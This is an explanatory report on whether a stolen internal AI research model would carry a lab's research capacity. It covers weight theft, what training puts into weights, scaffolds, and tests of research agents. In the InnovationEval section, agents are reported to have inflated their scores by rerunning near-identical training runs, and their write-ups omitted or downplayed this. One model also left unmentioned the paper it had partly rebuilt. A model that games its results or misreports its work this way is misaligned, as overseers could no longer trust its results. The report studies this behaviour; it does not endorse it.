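# Whether an internal AI research model is a portable copy of a lab's research capacity

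## What would it mean for a model to carry a lab's research capacity?

An internal research model is an unreleased or specially trained AI model that a developer uses to carry out its own AI research. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their newest models in-house for tasks that range from reviewing code to running experiments. A company can also train such a model on its own code, documents and experiment records. Someone who copied that model would have more than a good chatbot, but people who study AI security disagree about how much more. Some think the copy would contain most of what the company knows about building AI. Others think it would be only one of several inputs to research, and perhaps not the scarcest.

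*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often have these models in-house for weeks or months before release. The period was roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then released only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors. The gap between internal and public models could then widen, which would make the internal ones more attractive to steal.

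### The file, and what training puts in it

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into more text, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation that developers set by training. In pre-training, software adjusts the weights over vast quantities of text until the model predicts well what comes next. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen body of material, which could be a lab's internal documentation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks could be the lab's own engineering problems. All these stages change the same weights, so the finished file doesn't store what came from confidential sources separately from the rest.

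To do research, the model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and access to files. Developers call the model and scaffold together an agent. An agent can look up a lab's training code in a repository, much as an employee would, but a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get the repository.

A model's weights are literally portable. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in a little over two hours (8 × 10¹² bits at 10⁹ bits per second is 8,000 seconds). Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in the memory of the chips that run them, describes weights as months of engineering, curated data and millions of dollars of computing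 "in a compact, executable form".

Model weights are executable only with code to run them. A contributor to the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing* guessed that someone who had only the weights, as named blocks of numbers, might need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to get the model working, depending on how many novelties its architecture contained. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. The same contributor thought the situation unrealistic anyway, since thieves who reach the weights could probably take the important parts of the codebase too. It is therefore more useful to consider the weights and the code together, and a defender should assume that both would be stolen.

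Nobody can yet check such assumptions against a known case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### What research capacity consists of

Research capacity is the ability to keep producing better models, as distinct from the ability to run one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from a common account that names compute (computing power), data and algorithms as the three inputs to modern AI. That account is too coarse for the present question because "algorithms" covers a written training recipe, the judgement of the researcher who wrote it and the hours of work spent testing it, and a file might hold one of these without the others. A finer list has seven entries.

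| Input | What it covers | Could a weight file hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit recipes | Written choices about architecture, data and training that produce a given model | Yes in principle, if the lab trained the model on them, though perhaps with gaps and errors |
| Research skill | Choosing experiments, reading results, finding faults | In part; tacit knowledge, which nobody wrote down, has no direct way in |
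| Labour | The hours of work that research takes | The file supplies a worker that its holder can duplicate, but each hour of work needs chips |
| Compute | Chips and electricity for experiments, training runs and running finished models | No |
| Data | Training text, human ratings, graded tasks and the pipelines that prepare them | Traces of the data, not the collection; the model can also generate new data |
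| Training systems | Working clusters and the software that keeps large training runs going | Knowledge of the code, perhaps, but not the working system |
| Organisation | People, division of work, priorities, shared habits | No, beyond what written records convey |

Recipes are the entry where a lab's own choices matter most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one training recipe can exist simultaneously as code, internal documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described this kind of spread in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report. They said that most of the company's code is in a single repository and that, in the past, much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate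 repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one does not contain the weights. An intruder could evidently reach recipes without reaching a model, or a model without reaching recipes, but training a model on the repository would remove that separation.

Skill is harder to place. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded the discussions at their expert workshop, they counted knowing what does not work as part of an algorithmic insight. Researchers seldom publish their failed experiments, but a lab's internal logs may contain many of them, and a model trained on those logs could learn some of what does not work. It could not learn the hunch that stopped a researcher from trying something, unless she wrote it down or the model developed a similar hunch from practice.

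Research models are unusual because their labour can be copied, unlike an employee's. A thief could run one stolen weight file as a single worker or as thousands, depending on the hardware available. But Delaney and colleagues observe that models meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to company codebases, training infrastructure and compute for experiments, none of which is included in a weight file.

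### Using a model and being able to build one

The RAND report defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and says they represent "the capacity to build frontier AI". Its examples include the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The definition excludes weights, compute and raw data. The report argues that stealing insights benefits a thief differently from stealing weights. A thief with a weight file can run the model at once, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research. Stolen insights can't be run, but they can improve one generation of models after another.

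Their example is a thief who obtains the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication. The thief would have had no model to deploy but could have made every later language model more usable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen recipe is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, although that person could still sell it to someone better equipped.

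This division works well for a chatbot but starts to fail for a research model, and the RAND report addresses part of the problem. It warns against indiscriminately using highly sensitive insights to train models whose outputs outsiders can see, and it recommends keeping any model trained on such insights within the same security boundary as the insights. This advice makes sense only if a model can reveal some of what it learned, in which case someone who steals the weights also gets some of the insights. The report also notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, even when the model has had no special training.

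RAND's distinction between using a model and building one is also hard to apply to a research model, whether or not confidential documents are involved, because a research model is used to build models. Someone who runs it on AI research may find new insights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, likewise treats the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate quantities, but a lab that trains a capable research agent on its own secrets puts both into one object.

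### The portable-copy view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated this view most forcefully in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He wrote that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", and that an adversary could match trillions of dollars, the smartest minds and decades of work by stealing it. He most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher just before AI research began to accelerate itself. China could then, he argued, put copies to work immediately and erase any American lead, even if it had been far behind. His argument does not require confidential documents in the training data, because a good enough AI researcher could work out the lab's recipes again.

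His claim concerns future systems, since he thought that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not do much for China. At the time, he considered protecting algorithmic secrets arguably more urgent than protecting weights. He also thought that China might well outbuild the United States in computing clusters, so the thief in his scenario would already have much of what a weight file lacks.

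In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND report on insights, called weights a culmination of costly prerequisites: compute, enormous amounts of data, algorithmic improvements, and the talent and infrastructure that training budgets leave out. He cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief might still need the exact architecture and some machine-learning skill, but Nevo thought these "fairly small potatoes" beside the cost of producing the weights.

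That argument is strong when applied to the value of a finished model but weaker when applied to research capacity, because the price of a chatbot's answers in 2024 is weak evidence of what it costs to have thousands of agents run experiments. Nevo worried most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the developer has a better model a few months later. He accepted that it does matter for competition between countries, but held that a theft might still gain the attacker years.

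More recent writers have extended the cost argument. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could replicate a model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely". The thief would bypass the research behind the stolen model, but would still need research to build the next one. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, singles out specialised internal models that power AI research, arguing that they could help Chinese developers create next-generation systems and reach long-term parity.

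### The surrounding-assets view

The opposing case begins with the cost of running a stolen model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a hypothetical in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the compute spent on running models grows a hundredfold. In that case, stealing the weights saves the thief only the price of a training run, which falls about fourfold a year. The thief must still pay the much larger cost of running the model at scale. The theft would save more if training costs also kept rising.

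In an interview published in translation by MR Online, Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, called closed-source moats "fleeting" and said his company's real moat lay in the growth of its team, its accumulated know-how and its innovative culture. Liang has a reason to say that breakthroughs are not what matters, since he gives his away, but he has also staked a company on that view. His remark does not settle whether a team's know-how stays with the team once a model has trained on everything the team writes.

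In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post that its author describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that attackers would learn much about AI research from weights, which reveal the architecture "but not much else". The exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, which attackers could prompt to reveal trade secrets. A reader objected that current frontier models probably were not trained on the insights used to build them, and that prompting might fail to recover those insights even from a model that was. Neither Banerjee nor the reader offers a way to test these claims. Banerjee also remarks that attackers able to steal weights have probably stolen many of the secrets already, in which case a model that can recite them would give the attackers less new information than it seems to.

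### Three claims that need separate evidence

Some of this disagreement arises because writers are making different claims. One is that the model contains the lab's recipes, another is that it can do the research, and the strongest is that whoever holds the model can match the lab.

Here, a model knows a recipe if suitable prompting draws out correct details. One could test this with questions whose answers appear only in internal documents. Success would not show that the model can do research, because it might reproduce the settings of a training run perfectly and still miss why a new run is failing. Banerjee's exception for internal documents covers only knowledge of recipes.

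Whether the model can do the research depends on how well it performs without the lab's staff to choose problems and catch mistakes. Knowing trade secrets might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this, so a model trained only on public text might manage it. Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on the model having this ability.

Someone who holds the model could match the lab in two senses, by catching up with it or by keeping pace afterwards. A thief who copies the lab's best model catches up that day, at least in the model available. The thief may not keep pace, because the lab has the same model and continues its research. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. Suppose the thief's research previously moved at a tenth of the lab's pace. The stolen model raises the thief's pace from 0.1 to 0.5 times the lab's old pace, while the lab's own pace rises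 from 1 to 5. The thief gains a great deal but still moves at a tenth of the lab's pace.

The sum assumes that the model helps both sides equally, which may not be true. A thief gains more than the lab if the model also supplies recipes the lab already had. If the model does nearly all the research, the thief's slow start no longer matters much. But if the fivefold gain depends on enough chips to run the agents and their experiments, a thief without those chips gains less than that.

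## What of a lab's own work ends up in the model, and what stays outside it?

A stolen model can supply the lab's recipes only if it learned them in training or can work them out afresh. A developer can train its own work into a model by using internal code and documents, reinforcement learning on tasks taken from its own research problems, or records of its staff and agents at work. The first method mostly teaches facts and conventions, the second teaches working skill, and the third might convey some of the judgement that people use but don't write down. Google, Meta and OpenAI have each disclosed only fragments of what they do.

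### Internal code and documents

The simplest way to get a lab's work into a model is to add the lab's repositories, design documents and experiment reports to the pre-training text, or to fine-tune an existing model on them. The model learns best what recurs throughout the material, such as the names of internal libraries and the usual layout of a training job. It can also learn single facts, such as the batch size of a particular run, but less reliably. Experiment reports record what the lab tried and the results, so a model trained on thousands of them might also get better at guessing which kinds of change tend to help.

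Google has done this for years. Business Insider's *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose' to help employees write*, from February 2024, drew on internal documents about Goose, a language model only for Google's staff. One document described it as "trained on the sum total of 25 years of engineering expertise at Google". Employees could ask it about Google's own technologies and have it write code with internal tools. That expertise covers much besides AI research, so Goose copied Google's general engineering habits more than its AI recipes.

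In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google was putting more effort into models of this kind. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relayed its report that a new team led by Sebastian Borgeaud, formerly head of pre-training at Google DeepMind, would build better coding models, including some for internal use trained on Google's private codebase. The Decoder reported that Google was using that codebase because its internal code looks very different from public code. It also reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told employees that stronger coding skills were a step towards AI that can improve itself.

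According to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, Google cannot release the models it trains this way because they contain trade secrets. If that is right, people at Google believe that such a model could reveal some of the code it trained on. The restriction is weak evidence that a model would do so, since a cautious legal department might impose it without testing any model. Capital Brief adds that the internal models can still help Google improve the models it does release.

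A lab can also leave its code out of training and let the agent search the repository. Search returns the exact, current text, but only if the agent searches for the right thing. Training teaches the model patterns that it applies without a search. Android Authority reports that training on private code "could improve internal performance", but gives no comparison with a public model that can search the same code. The two methods may be close substitutes for the lab, but a thief who steals the weight file gets much less of the lab's work if the lab relies on search.

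### Reinforcement learning on the lab's own problems

Suppose a training run failed because of a bug in the code that loads data, and an engineer took two days to find it. The lab can restore the broken code, give it to a model along with the logs, and write a program that checks whether the repaired run behaves properly. After training on thousands of such tasks, the model may learn to check the data loader first, even if no document in the lab ever described that habit.

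OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, similarly says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The card's section on training does not disclose whether any of the reinforcement learning tasks came from OpenAI's own research.

Training on graded attempts teaches a model skills much more readily than facts. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, so a million graded attempts convey at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about what the graders wanted. The model can also pick up facts from the files and error messages in each task, especially where its successful attempts repeat them. But it mostly gets better at choosing among things it could already do some of the time.

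A sense of which experiments are worth running is harder to train this way, because someone has to run an experiment before anyone can grade the choice. A lab could avoid running new experiments by showing the model several past proposals, asking which one helped most, and grading the answer against the known result. The model would then learn what had worked at the model sizes and on the data the lab had already tried. Its judgement might be poorer on new kinds of model, where the lab most needs good judgement.

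Some developers think certain skills have to be trained into the weights. The Chinese company MiniMax argues this in its account of M2.7, a model it used in the model's own development. MiniMax found that prompts alone could not get a team of agents to keep to their roles, follow a protocol and challenge each other's reasoning. The model had to "internalize" these behaviours as native capabilities. MiniMax does not describe the training that achieved this, and teamwork among agents is a general skill that another developer could also train.

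### Records of staff and agents at work

A model can learn some tacit knowledge indirectly, from recordings of people at work. A month-long log of a researcher's computer shows which runs she stopped early, which graphs she opened first and which of an agent's suggestions she rejected, even if she never explained why. A model that learns to predict her next action has to learn some approximation of her reasons, though it may be crude. For example, the log would look the same whether she stopped a run because it looked hopeless or because a colleague needed the chips. The log also doesn't show which decisions were good unless someone adds the outcomes.

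Meta began collecting records of this general kind in 2026. Citing Reuters, Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company was installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training, on a designated list of apps and websites. Meta said its models struggled with basic computer use, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help them improve just by doing their daily work. Although this stated aim was modest, recordings of an AI researcher's screen would also capture some research practice.

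TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reported in June that Meta had halted the programme because people across the company could see the recorded data. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap it. Mathur's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme was still suspended and that Meta had not said whether it ever used the data to train a model. An intruder who wanted to study Meta's working methods would probably have preferred the raw recordings to any model trained on them.

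Agents can leave fuller records than people do, since much of their work passes through the scaffold as text. MiniMax says that on a typical day in its reinforcement learning team, a researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews the literature, tracks the experiment's specification, launches the runs, reads the logs, fixes code and proposes changes. People step in for critical decisions. A transcript of such a session would contain the agent's mistakes and the researcher's corrections, making it close to ideal training material for research judgement. MiniMax does not disclose whether it trains on these transcripts.

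### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the European Union's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text drawn from the public web, partners, other third parties and AI-generated data. The training section of the system card mentions only "diverse datasets" and filtering. According to the summary, OpenAI may also train on individuals' conversations with ChatGPT and their work with Codex, its coding agent, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI could likewise train on records of its own staff working with its agents.

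The summary does not mention OpenAI's own code, research documents or experiment records. The closest it comes is saying that OpenAI and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", such as samples of knowledge work produced by experienced professionals. That wording neither includes nor excludes internal research material. OpenAI also used specialised internal models to generate some of the training data. If any of those models had trained on confidential work, traces of it could have reached Astra indirectly, but OpenAI does not disclose what they trained on.

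According to the system card, OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI evidently keeps records of internal agent work in a form that it can run new models on. It could also use these records as reinforcement learning tasks, although the card only describes using them for testing.

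Both documents concern a model that OpenAI sells. A developer has much more reason to keep its most sensitive work out of a model that millions of strangers can question than out of one that only its own researchers use. The lack of information about Astra is therefore poor evidence about internal research models.

### How much would fit

If a lab did train a model on everything its staff had written, the material would fit many times over. The usual estimate of a model's storage comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, who trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string 704 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers measured memorisation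 as

memorised bits = H(X) − H(X | model)

where H(X) is the information in the whole set of strings and H(X | model) is the number of bits that someone would still need to write the set down with the trained model's help. As they enlarged the set, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters, one fifty-thousandth as many. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which infers the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in a different set-up, in which models memorised random labels. Even at that rate, a trillion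 parameters would hold about 100 gigabytes.

A lab's writing is small by comparison. A thousand researchers who each wrote 2,000 words every working day for five years would produce 2.5 billion words, or about 15 gigabytes of plain text. Code would add to that, and automatic logs could add far more, though they are often repetitive and compress well. The recipe for a single model might fill a hundred pages, or around 300 kilobytes.

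However, a model's capacity is shared among everything it trains on. Those 2.5 billion words are about 3.3 billion tokens, or roughly one part in 3,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with real web text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less of each passage and learned more of the patterns that passages had in common. Once the training set was large enough and free of duplicates, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

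A model would probably retain little of the exact wording of an ordinary internal memo that appears once among trillions of words. A lab can change that by repeating the memo, or by fine-tuning on internal documents after the general training. It may need many repetitions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. So how much of the training a lab devotes to its own documents matters more than the size of the file.

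### Stored facts that the model cannot retrieve

A model can memorise a document perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer, in six sentences. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked the models about the other half.

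When the training text had one biography per person, the models predicted the first word of each fact in it with over 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second group correctly. Training repeated each biography between 540 and 1,350 times, but neither this repetition nor larger models nor different fine-tuning settings solved the problem. When each person instead had five biographies, with varied wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. The models had failed because the training text gave each fact in only one wording, however often it was repeated.

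Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to where the models stored the facts. When a biography never changes, a model can predict the employer from all the text before it, including the birth date, city and university, without having to connect the employer with the person's name. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could identify the employer only about 2% of the time just after the name, but almost every time just before the employer appeared in the text. With five varied biographies, the classifier succeeded almost every time as soon as the model had read the name.

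A lab's records probably state some facts many times in different words and others only once. A major design decision turns up in a proposal, the code, review comments, chat and the final report. A minor failed experiment may survive only as one line that a script wrote to a log, with its details in the same order as in every other line. A model trained on all of this would probably recall the major decisions well and the small failures badly. Knowledge of what does not work is one of the main reasons to think such a model would be valuable to a thief, and poor recall of failures would weaken that reason.

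A developer can improve recall with fairly little effort. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite important documents in several ways before training. They also found that mixing questions and answers into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. Rewriting some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies had not changed. A lab with many well-discussed projects might therefore get better recall of its obscure ones without deliberately rewriting any documents.

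These experiments used invented facts and models with fewer than a billion parameters, although Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results at a billion in a follow-up. Present research models train on much more varied text and may do better. In the single-biography experiments, the facts were in the weights all along, so a lab that checked for leaks by questioning its model would have underestimated what the file contained.

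### What stays outside the weights

Besides the scaffold and the lab's repositories, a working research agent relies on memory files, which hold notes that it or earlier agents kept. The weights also lack anything the lab learns after training ends. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for Astra's training data and 3 September as its European release date, so the model was already four weeks out of date at that release. A stolen copy would fall further behind with every experiment the lab ran.

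Much of the accumulated knowledge of MiniMax's M2.7 sits in ordinary files. During development, MiniMax had the model update its memory and write dozens of "skills" to help with reinforcement learning experiments. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent reads when it needs them. An internal version of M2.7 also built a research scaffold that connects the agent to data pipelines, training environments and persistent memory.

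In another exercise, M2.7 worked unsupervised to improve a model's programming performance. For more than 100 rounds, it studied failures, edited the scaffold's code, ran tests and kept or reversed each change. It found better sampling settings, wrote more specific guidelines for the work and added a check for agents stuck in loops. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests but cites no outside confirmation. None of the improvements MiniMax lists required a change to the weights.

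MiniMax has also published M2.7's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so anyone can download what would have to be stolen from a company that keeps its weights private. Downloading the weights does not give them the notes and skills that MiniMax's agents wrote during development. It is hard to judge how much this matters, because MiniMax has not compared how well the model does research with and without those files.

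ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to lab secrets, gives a clearer measurement of the scaffold's effect. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold. (ARC Prize calls them harnesses.) The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

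The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark roughly tripled once the scaffold kept its reasoning and condensed its context (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

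Astra's weights did the reasoning in both cases, and the better scaffold stopped the model from losing its work, so the gap does not mean that a third of Astra's ability lies outside its weights. The gap also would not give a lab much protection. Both features are general-purpose software, and anyone running a stolen model on their own machines would have access to its full reasoning and could preserve it. Judging by the scores, though, a thief with a crude scaffold might at first get much less from a model than its owner does.

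ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third scaffold, where it could write and run programs. In one maze game, the model first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Someone who copied only the weights would not have those programs, but their copy of Astra could probably write them again after playing the game for a while. A copied model may also be able to rebuild much of a research scaffold, given that M2.7 built one for MiniMax.

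Material outside the weights may be no harder to steal than the weights themselves. MiniMax tested M2.7 with 40 skills of more than 2,000 tokens each, a little over 80,000 tokens in total, or roughly 320 kilobytes. An intruder could copy files of that size instantly and would be much less likely to attract attention than someone moving a terabyte. The lab can at least store the files apart from the model, with separate access controls, which it can't do with anything it trains into the weights.

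Experimental results are the hardest part for a thief to replace. If a memory file records that a certain change to the training data failed at large scale, a thief who has the model but not the file may have to rerun the experiment, which the model cannot do without the chips.

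## How much AI research can such a model do without the lab's people?

A thief who runs a stolen research model doesn't have the lab's researchers to choose its problems and catch its mistakes. In 2026, two groups outside the big AI companies tested how well current models do research without such help. In both tests, the agents ran experiments for days but fell far short of the human research they were trying to match. OpenAI and Anthropic report that agents now do a large and growing part of their research work, but with the companies' own researchers available to help.

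### Rediscovering a training technique

The research organisation Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent a useful training technique by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the early results on 9 October. Epoch asked agents to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, and to beat a strong existing method. It compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper in training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) and no internet access.

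Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's produced a small one, apparently by copying earlier methods the model knew. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%.

Both agents also inflated their reported scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. If scores from runs of the same method vary along a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average, even when the method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved versions of a model in training).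 Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully.

Epoch also tested models that already knew the answer. A stolen model that had learned its lab's recipes would be in a similar position. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had built the task. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

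A model can therefore have a recipe and still fail to carry it out without help. A lab's internal records would describe the recipe more fully than a published paper does, often with working code, so a model trained on them might do better than Astra did. Even so, Epoch's result is evidence against assuming that a thief who can extract a recipe from a model can also get the model to carry it out.

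InnovationEval has so far covered only one technique, and it compares agents with a published success. Most research ideas fail, so a competent human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen short. The released version of Fable 5 may also be less capable than what Anthropic has in-house. Its system card, quoted in Willison (2026), describes new measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier model development, such as building pre-training pipelines. Those measures may not have affected Epoch's post-training task, but Anthropic would have no reason to apply them to an internal research model. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

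### Two questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve, which much research doesn't have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on open questions instead. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and the paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

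One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and how far a developer can control them. The other was how to build a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables, so that users know when new data no longer resembles the old. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credits for GPU experiments, its own virtual machine and full web access.

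The authors rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the detector paper scored 1. But the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

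Both authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but stopped after five hours because the first had given some positive results. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

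Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A human supervisor who read the same reviews could have told the agent to drop the approach on the second day.

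Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a lab could train better research agents by using the reviewers' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can tell the difference, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the researchers repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. This agent made no new contribution either, although it found a real dataset of the right kind, where the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

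Two questions make a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them less open to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and much of the raw material so that others can judge. Still, the low scores seem to reflect flaws in the papers rather than the graders' taste, since both papers broke the conference's page limit and the agents' own reviewers had also faulted them.

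Some AI-written papers have done better. One of three papers written by AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

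### What the labs measure

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for each workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices.

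These figures show heavy use, but not necessarily faster progress. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since records began in January 2025, but notes that its computing power grew a great deal over that period.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning remained a minimal share. Counting tokens somewhat understates planning, because a decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of words. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

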